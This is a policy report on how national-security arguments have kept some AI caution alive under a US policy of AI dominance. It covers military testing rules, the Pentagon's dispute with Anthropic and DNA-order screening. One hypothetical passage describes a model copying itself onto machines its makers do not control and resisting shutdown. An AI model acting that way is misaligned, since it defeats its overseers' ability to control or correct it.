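# National-security arguments for AI caution when US policy aims at dominance

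## What does US policy mean by winning at AI, and when has a form of caution survived?

Since January 2025, the stated aim of United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has been dominance, meaning global leadership in the technology that no rival can challenge. The rival is nearly always China. President Donald Trump's administration treats AI as a race and has rejected most proposals to slow development or regulate AI companies. Some forms of caution have survived, and their supporters have mostly argued for them on national-security grounds. Caution here means any step that slows, checks or restricts an AI system, or materials someone might misuse with its help, such as testing a system before release, refusing an export or running a background check on someone buying DNA.

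### The order and the plan

In his main executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, Joe Biden promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. A later president can cancel it.

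The new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is two pages long in the Federal Register. Its one-sentence policy section makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order takes its definition of AI from an existing statute but does not define dominance.

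Officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new goal. They also had 180 days to write an action plan. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a register of AI policies, describes the change as a shift from managing risk to removing barriers.

At first it was unclear how much safety work would be cut along with the barriers. In March 2025 the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* noted that officials who talked about deregulation were targeting diversity rules, not engineering safety, and predicted that Trump's framework would closely resemble Biden's. This was about half right. The plan released in July called for removing diversity, misinformation and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, and it kept a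 place for testing models. But it also directed every federal agency to look for rules of any kind that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment".

That plan is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then his special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting as national security adviser. They sorted some thirty topics under three pillars:

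- **"Accelerate AI Innovation"** is the longest. It is mainly about deregulation and getting people to use AI, on the view that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It would also steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Congress had just stripped a ten-year ban on such laws out of a budget bill, and Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, read the funding threat as a second try at the same thing.
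- **"Build American AI Infrastructure"** deals with data centres, chip factories and the power to run them. The slogan is "Build, Baby, Build!"
- **"Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security"** combines selling American AI to allies with keeping advanced chips away from China.

The cautious passages are scattered through the document. They cover dependable AI for the military, research into why models behave as they do, screening of DNA orders, tighter export controls (US rules on which technology may go to which countries), and government tests of frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time). The introduction provides a basis for all of them, since it requires officials to prevent misuse and theft of American technology and to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

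### What would count as winning

The plan defines winning in several ways, and these can conflict. In one passage the winner is whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" and so sets the world's standards. Elsewhere it is the country with the most powerful systems, or the one whose technology its allies build on. A country could have the strongest model and still lose the market for free ones. Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS commentators, thought in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, were already ahead of American ones in both ability and use. Chilukuri raised a different problem, that a public call for "dominance" is unlikely to reassure foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies. The ambiguity matters most for exports, since a large sale of chips abroad is a win when measured by market share but possibly a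 loss when measured by the size of the American lead.

Trump's own version is simpler. When a reporter in Ireland asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Analysts usually measure this lead of American AI over China's in months of progress. Trump also said that winning would itself help with the technology's risks.

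The plan compares the AI race to the space race, which ended when astronauts walked on the Moon. But in the quotation that opens the plan, Trump calls on the country to "achieve and maintain" dominance, a goal with no end date. So there is no point at which the race is over and the country can be cautious without risking its lead. Anyone who proposes a cautious step has to show that it helps the lead, or at least doesn't reduce it.

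The goal has also been steady. A December 2025 order in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats the aim of "dominance across many domains". In October 2026 Jay Clayton, newly in charge of AI policy, said the president's instruction was to make sure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" (Political Wire, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). Scott Kupor, who helps lead Clayton's task force, told Curi "we need to win" (*Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026).

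### One test, three framings

A framing is the reason someone gives for a policy. Suppose the government wants to test whether a new model can break into computer networks without human help.

A consumer advocate would defend the test by arguing that criminals will use such a model to empty bank accounts, so somebody should check it before it goes on sale. Someone who fears human extinction would worry that the model might copy itself onto machines its makers do not control and then resist being switched off. A defence official would argue that Chinese hackers could use a stolen copy to attack the American power grid, and that Chinese companies may soon have a model just as good, so Washington needs to learn now what to expect.

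The test and its scoring are the same in all three cases, but the framing affects everything around the test, such as which agency runs it, who gets to read the results and which result counts as alarming. The Action Plan uses the third framing. According to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the plan justifies testing American models on the grounds that the dangers in them are a preview of what adversaries will have later.

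The framings are hard to tell apart because different camps use the same words to mean different things. "Safety" means extinction risk to one camp and bias and discrimination to another, as Gage points out in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups that fight over AI policy. People also switch framings on purpose. An early example is the Stimson Center's article, which defends safeguards on the ground that the public will trust safe American products and buy more of them, preserving the country's competitive edge.

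Appeals to competition with China work at least as well against caution as for it. An April article in UnHerd (2025) predicted that opponents of AI regulation would increasingly describe regulation as capitulation to China, and cited Senator Ted Cruz, who had told his podcast audience that if killer robots are coming he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". It also predicted that once the security risks became undeniable, these opponents would call for superficial guardrails and carry on as before. If that is even partly right, an official's stated concern about security risks doesn't indicate whether AI development will slow down.

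### Who decides

The White House officials who handle AI have changed often. Sacks was the first AI "czar". Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, then coordinated the agencies for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Stephen Miller took over her post on 9 November 2026, days after the Republicans lost control of Congress, as *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (Whisnant, 2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became czar in October. He and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that Vice President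 JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. The group has 120 days to report. Having an intelligence chief in charge suits people who argue from national security, but Clayton's colleagues disagree with one another. Curi found that Bessent and Wiles were quietly encouraging some oversight, while Sacks was wary of anything that might slow development.

The Pentagon buys AI for war and intelligence work, and its most prominent voice on the subject, Emil Michael, shares Sacks's wariness.

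The Commerce Department administers most controls on chip exports. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The administration has renamed the center CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the title. The center's independence is in some doubt because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff had begun answering informally to a White House office.

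China hawks in Congress think US policy should put limiting China's power first, so they are likely to support some kinds of caution and oppose others. Populist Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley have more domestic reasons for caution. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) places them in a camp called the Skeptics, who worry about lost jobs, the power of a small technology elite, and harm to children and local communities. Some more establishment Republicans, such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have voiced these concerns too. Both groups face opponents of regulation, including Sacks and many Silicon Valley investors, who see safety warnings as a ploy by the biggest AI companies to lock in rules that favour them (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

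Companies on both sides have money at stake, since a rule can cost a firm sales or cost its competitors more. According to Gage's November edition of *The AI Factions* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a political network that wants one federal law to override the states' AI laws. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave it another $25 million. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side whose network wants binding rules for frontier developers.

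### Five steps from a mention to a result

Because so many people use the language of security for opposite purposes, it is useful to ask how far each argument for caution got. There are five steps, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Step | What has to exist | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named in a policy text | A passage in an order, plan or strategy | Nobody has to act on it |
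| 2. Funded | Money from Congress or an agency, and someone who receives it | The work may influence no decision |
| 3. Promised voluntarily | A public commitment, usually by a company | The company can drop it |
| 4. Required by a binding rule | A law, regulation or contract term that someone can enforce | Nobody may enforce it |
| 5. Shown to have delayed or blocked a system | A model, weapon or shipment held back, and evidence that caution was the cause | The delay may be short |

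A measure doesn't have to go through these levels in order. Congress can fund research even if no plan mentions it, and a company can hold back a model even if no rule forbids its release.

A prominent recent example of the third step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In December the task force and the companies agreed on dates, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to *White House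 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Kupor thinks such promises have more force than they seem to. He and other officials argue that once an auditor has reported a problem to a company's board, securities law can constrain the company about as much as a regulator could. That may be true if the company misleads its investors, but securities law does not forbid it to build a dangerous model and describe it accurately.

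The fifth step is the hardest to prove. A company that cites safety when it postpones a release may in fact have run short of computing power. Military and intelligence agencies keep many decisions secret, so a lack of known delays at the Pentagon is weaker evidence that none occurred than a similar lack among commercial products.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the plan as "enacted", but Congress never voted on it. The entry also notes that the plan applies mainly to the government and not to private companies. Under each topic, the plan lists "recommended policy actions". CSET's analysts called its key proposals "just that — proposals", limited to the tools that federal agencies already have.

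Their summary also shows which proposals the president chose to act on at once. The day the plan came out, he signed three orders to carry out parts of it. They covered faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models the government buys. He signed no order that day on testing for dangerous abilities, research into how models work, or DNA screening.

Policy is also easier to cut than to build, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, whereas a testing programme needs staff, a budget and some leverage over the companies. Even Order 14179, which set the goal of dominance, is subject to funding from Congress and gives no one a right to enforce it in court. Biden's order gave far more detailed instructions on safety, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

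## Does the argument for reliable weapons slow anything down at the Pentagon?

The Action Plan's passage on dependable military AI should be the easiest of its cautious passages to defend in Washington, because nobody at the Pentagon wants a weapon that attacks the wrong target.

The argument starts with commanders, who decide where to send troops partly by what each weapon is likely to do. If a drone sometimes mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one, its commander has to keep friendly trucks out of the area, assign someone to watch the drone, or not use it. Each option makes the drone less useful. If testing shows that the mistake happens only in heavy rain, the commander can use the drone freely in dry weather. A tested drone is therefore more useful in battle than an untested one of the same design, so even someone who cares only about winning should want the tests.

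Having an enemy strengthens the case for reliable weapons, because opponents look for whatever confuses a weapon and will build many copies of any decoy that works. It is better for the army's own testers to find such a decoy first.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, used this argument in a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that a rushed change to the rules on autonomous weapons could endanger American troops, allies and partners, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened its testing (Gallego, 2026).

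### What the argument supports

Some invented numbers make the limits of the argument easier to see. Suppose an army fights for 100 days and picks 100 targets a day from drone footage, or 10,000 in all. Human analysts working alone get 2% of them wrong, meaning the thing in the picture is not a military target. New software gets 1% wrong, or 100 targets. Suppose also that testers, given the chance, would find that 80 of those 100 mistakes come from the 2,000 pictures taken at dusk. The commander could then give the dusk pictures back to the analysts, who would make 40 mistakes, and keep the software for daylight, where it makes only 20.

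| Who picks the targets | Mistakes per day | Mistakes in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 2 | 200 |
| Untested software | 1 | 100 |
| Tested software by day, analysts at dusk | 0.6 | 60 |

Testing before the war prevents 40 mistakes and causes none. If the war has already begun, the analysts have to do all the work during the tests, which results in 2 mistakes a day instead of 0.6. Each day of testing then adds 1.4 mistakes, so after about 29 days the delay has caused more mistakes than the tests can prevent.

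That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the analysts were as accurate as the software, no test within the 100 days would be too long. An average also doesn't show the worst cases. One of the mistaken targets might be a hospital or the army's own headquarters, and an enemy who learned that the software had a problem at dusk would attack then.

But none of these variations gives anyone a reason to develop AI more slowly. If next year's model will get only 0.5% wrong, the army should want it sooner. The argument supports testing a model before using it, but also building a more reliable model as fast as possible.

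### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is older than the current AI boom. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

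The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban them or require a person to approve each shot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a guide to AI provisions in defence legislation, quote a congressional analyst who says this judgment can mean studying the area and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

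The testing rules are more concrete. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get an operator's input. Operators must have a clear way to switch functions off. Later changes to the system require further tests to check that the safety features still work.

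Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before troops receive them. These approvals are the part of the directive that could stop a weapon outright. One branch of the directive's flow chart ends with the words "Do not develop or field the system."

That chart doesn't apply to many systems. If a weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, it counts as semi-autonomous and skips the senior review, even when software finds and ranks the candidates. The software in the example above would therefore skip the review if an officer chose from its list, but the testing rules would still apply if it were part of a weapon. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks are also exempt from the review. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or software that isn't part of a weapon system. *Defining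 Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon, which would require a new definition.

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's safety goal is modest. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, and it rules out pursuing the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". When the 2023 version came out, advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the process without adding major new limits.

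The Pentagon's 2023 directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In late July Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions instead of an overhaul. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

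### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a six-page AI strategy under Hegseth's name. It was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy quotes the goal of dominance from Executive Order 14179 and applies it to war. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

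He did not define alignment. Among AI researchers the word means that a system pursues what the people in charge of it intend, and Basumallik and colleagues take the sentence as a sign that the Pentagon will choose speed when speed and security conflict. In a memo about bureaucracy it could also refer to agreement between offices. The orders that follow make the priority clear on either reading:

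- **New models.** The Pentagon's AI office must arrange for its suppliers' latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
- **Seven lead projects.** One, called Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.
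- **Waivers.** A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- **Contracts.** Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use", and the department was to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

The memo also tells officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, hiring, contracting, and testing and certification. For testing, that could mean faster tests or fewer of them. The memo requires monthly figures on how fast the lead projects deploy their systems. It also requires measures of how much people use the systems and how they affect missions, but no figure on errors or accidents.

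The waiver power matters most for Directive 3000.09, which is a department policy, not a statute. On its face, the board could waive the directive's testing rules, although the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review. A reliability requirement is therefore fairly weak protection if it exists only in Pentagon policy, but the board cannot waive one that Congress has written into law.

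### What Congress has required

Congress sets military policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law shortly before Hegseth's memo, has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many speed up adoption, but several deal with testing and assessment, and Basumallik and colleagues go through them in detail.

Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to set up a team that will write a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, including their performance, testing and security. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. But under Hegseth's memo, a model that a company releases in January 2027 should reach military users in February, four months before the framework is due.

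The section also leaves gaps. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users in the department each year, and the definition leaves out systems still in research or testing. A very powerful model available to forty intelligence officers would not count as major. Congress set no minimum score either, so the department decides what score is good enough.

Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The committee must propose ways to evaluate such systems and keep humans in charge of decisions, and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. As of the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had met the April deadline for setting it up.

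Another provision, Section 1513, requires security standards for companies that develop or host AI for the military, to guard against dangers such as insider threats and tampering with training data. But when the department applies those standards to contractors, it must weigh their benefits against the drawback of "slowing down" AI development and deployment. Congress thus treated a slowdown as a drawback that security benefits must justify, rather than as a way to improve security.

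Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the weapon, the reason and the expected length of the waiver, and most of it must be unclassified. The act does not stop the department from granting the waiver.

Other provisions are meant to make testing quicker. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the 2026 act sets up an alternative test pathway for new capabilities. For 2027, the committee proposed regional test hubs and a central register of test sites, so that the services could use them more efficiently. In the worked example above, halving the time a test takes helps as much as halving its cost, so these measures fit the reliability argument well, provided the quicker tests still find the faults.

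The Senate's proposal for fiscal 2027 goes further. On 10 June, five days after Trump ordered the directive's revision, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that would turn much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it chose its targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft also sets criteria for testing and would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

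The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would also create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems, and it includes provisions on matters such as China's use of AI chips. So its supporters could back both more autonomous weapons and proper testing of them. The Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

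The bill gives the main testing job to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The bill has also moved slowly. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026), but in July a 50–46 vote in the full Senate was not enough to take it up (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). That version separately requires updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited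 the act by its Senate bill number. The Senate's testing rules have no legal force until the two chambers agree on a text and the president signs it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, made the reliability argument directly to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon excluded the company. The company had relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the later court opinion.

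Anthropic's reason for the weapons restriction was that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, so more reliable models could make that restriction unnecessary. The surveillance restriction is different because even a perfectly reliable model could be used to spy on people.

Hegseth's January memo conflicted with both restrictions. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk to the department's systems, and the company learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

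The phrase "any lawful use" restrains the military less than it seems to, because no law forbids the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons, and much of what does restrain it is in Directive 3000.09, which it can waive or rewrite. A company that accepts the phrase has no contractual say over how well the Pentagon tests a weapon before putting the company's model in it. If the Senate's proposal became law, the testing requirements would be part of what "lawful" means, and a supplier would have less need to put its own in the contract.

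The government answered that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, summarises the position as a refusal to depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations. This objection is serious because if a company can veto a use in peacetime, officers have to wonder whether it would try to do so in the middle of a war.

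Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The exclusion was based on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a national-security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Henderson dissented.

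On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with one by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation of the company. It says the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

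By 20 November the court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now the September ruling stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out.

### Did reliability lose, or did the supplier?

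The penalty on Anthropic looks more like a response to its contract restrictions than to its warning about reliability. According to press accounts, the appeals ruling concerned whether the Pentagon had grounds to see the supplier as a risk, and did not find that Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. Similarly, a jet engine maker gives the air force useful information when it warns that an engine fails above a certain altitude. But if the maker's contract also forbids flights above that altitude, the air force may well look for another engine, even if it agrees with the warning.

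The Senate's proposal is the best evidence for this reading. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) traced it to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The proposal would address both of the company's concerns by requiring human judgment over lethal force and forbidding the use of AI to monitor or profile people in the United States. A Republican-led committee approved it three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over conditions with a similar purpose. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Members of Congress can demand such limits without being treated as a security risk.

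Still, the supplier's role cannot explain everything. In his January memo, more than six weeks before he met Amodei, Hegseth ranked slowness as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. The request to cut the test office and the order to revise the directive did not depend on any company's contract. Pentagon leaders were therefore already giving more weight to speed and less to reliability, and critics who say military urgency lowers safety standards can cite the memo. The dispute added a penalty for a supplier that tried to enforce the reliability argument through its contract.

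The argument reaches the fourth of the yardstick's five steps, a binding rule, but only in a weak form. Directive 3000.09 binds officers and contractors, but their superiors can waive it. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to build an assessment framework and report its waivers. The Pentagon's own request moves funding, the second step, in the wrong direction.

There is no public case of the fifth step, in which worries about reliability delay or block a weapon. Secrecy may partly explain this, since the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive (DefenseScoop, 2026). The visible decisions mostly favor speed. In early December the leaders of a Pentagon effort called Project Agincourt set near-term deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth had proposed only two months before (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to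 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Claude is the only prominent AI system the Pentagon is known to have ordered off its networks this year, and it did so because of the maker's restrictions rather than a failed test. The assessments due by January 2028 could produce the first failed test, but the act would not oblige the Pentagon to stop using a model that failed.

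## Why has screening of DNA orders kept support, and is it enforced?

Testing a weapon takes time, so Pentagon leaders have to trade reliability against speed. Screening DNA orders does not force this tradeoff on anyone who builds or buys AI. It has supporters in both parties, among the companies that sell DNA, and at the largest AI companies. Yet the federal government did not issue a rule with penalties until November 2026, and that rule does not take full effect until October 2027.

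### What a seller checks

Biologists can submit a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. This can cost as little as seven to nine cents per base pair (one unit of the sequence), according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026). Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and medicines, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus or toxin.

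In synthesis screening, DNA sellers check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. To check the order, software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for further review. The software looks at both the DNA and the protein it would produce, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

A match doesn't show bad intent, since anyone developing a flu vaccine needs pieces of flu virus. So the seller also checks the buyer's identity, the institution behind the order and whether the stated research makes sense. The seller should fill a known vaccine laboratory's order for flu DNA after a short delay and refuse a buyer who cannot name a laboratory.

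The weak point of screening is that each seller sees only its own orders, so someone could split a dangerous sequence among several companies and join the pieces later. Hopkins (2025), in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, notes that sellers currently cannot tell whether a fragment they sell fits with fragments from elsewhere. Hopkins proposes an independent body that would receive reports from all sellers and look for sequences split this way, without showing any company another's orders. This body would probably need money from Congress.

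### How the policy outlived Biden's AI order

For most of its history, screening was voluntary. In 2006 the Guardian newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. Sellers began checking orders in the late 2000s, partly to protect their reputations. An industry consortium set common standards so that buyers could not shop around for a careless company. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) trace this history in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The first federal guidance, in 2010, was only a "best practice", according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

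The first federal screening requirement came out of AI policy. Biden's 2023 order on AI required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and OSTP announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage the risks of AI. Anyone with federal money for life-science research would have to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that followed the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From April 2025, sellers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) or more. From October 2026, the minimum would drop to 50, and sellers would also need a way to detect short pieces that fit together.

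When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the framework's status became uncertain. But on 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for stronger enforcement. The order also required legislative proposals within 180 days. ARI welcomed this requirement in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) as a way to cover laboratories that receive no federal money.

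The May order was about dangerous laboratory work in general. It also dealt with "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a germ more contagious or more deadly. AI returned as a reason two months later, in the Action Plan, which made three proposals on biosecurity:

- Institutions with federal research money should have to use sellers and DNA-making machines with robust screening, and the government should enforce this instead of accepting sellers' word.
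- OSTP should bring companies and agencies together to set up data sharing among sellers, so that they can spot fraudulent or malicious customers.
- CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, should evaluate AI models for national-security risks, including biological ones.

Within fifteen months, the White House had defended screening as AI safety, as laboratory safety and as protection against misuse of AI. The central rule, that recipients of federal money had to buy from sellers that screen, hardly changed from one president or justification to the next.

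### Fifteen months late

The replacement framework was due in early August 2025. In September 2026, the health department was still promising an update "once the new framework is available" on its page about the old one, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The October 2026 date for the old framework's second stage also passed.

In the meantime, sellers vouched for their own screening. In July 2026 the DNA company Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron stated on its website's *Sequence Screening* page that it complied with the framework under Biden's revoked order. The company may well screen carefully, but a buyer had only its statement to rely on.

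The White House finally issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the policy in its commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

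NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will do most of the work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and try to get test orders past suppliers' screening. This testing is the biggest change from the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers' own declarations.

Violating the policy can lead to an immediate loss of funding and a ban on new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

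| Promise | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the 2024 framework | August 2025 | Issued in November 2026; full force in October 2027 |
| Legislative proposals from the administration | November 2025 | None that the White House appears to have published |
| Data sharing among sellers | No date | No working system announced |

The last row matters because sellers cannot solve the problem of split orders alone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the new policy but still counts split orders among its weaknesses, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by Science magazine. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

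The other half of the May 2025 order, on gain-of-function research, moved somewhat faster. In July 2026 the health department announced a government-wide ban on federal funding for gain-of-function research it considers dangerous (WBAP, *Trump Locks In Federal Funding Ban On Dangerous Gain-Of-Function Research*, 2026). Scientists had mixed views of the ban, and even some who wanted tighter rules found the wording vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

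### The bills in Congress

The November policy does not cover buyers without federal money, and a later administration can revise it. Only Congress can remove these two limits.

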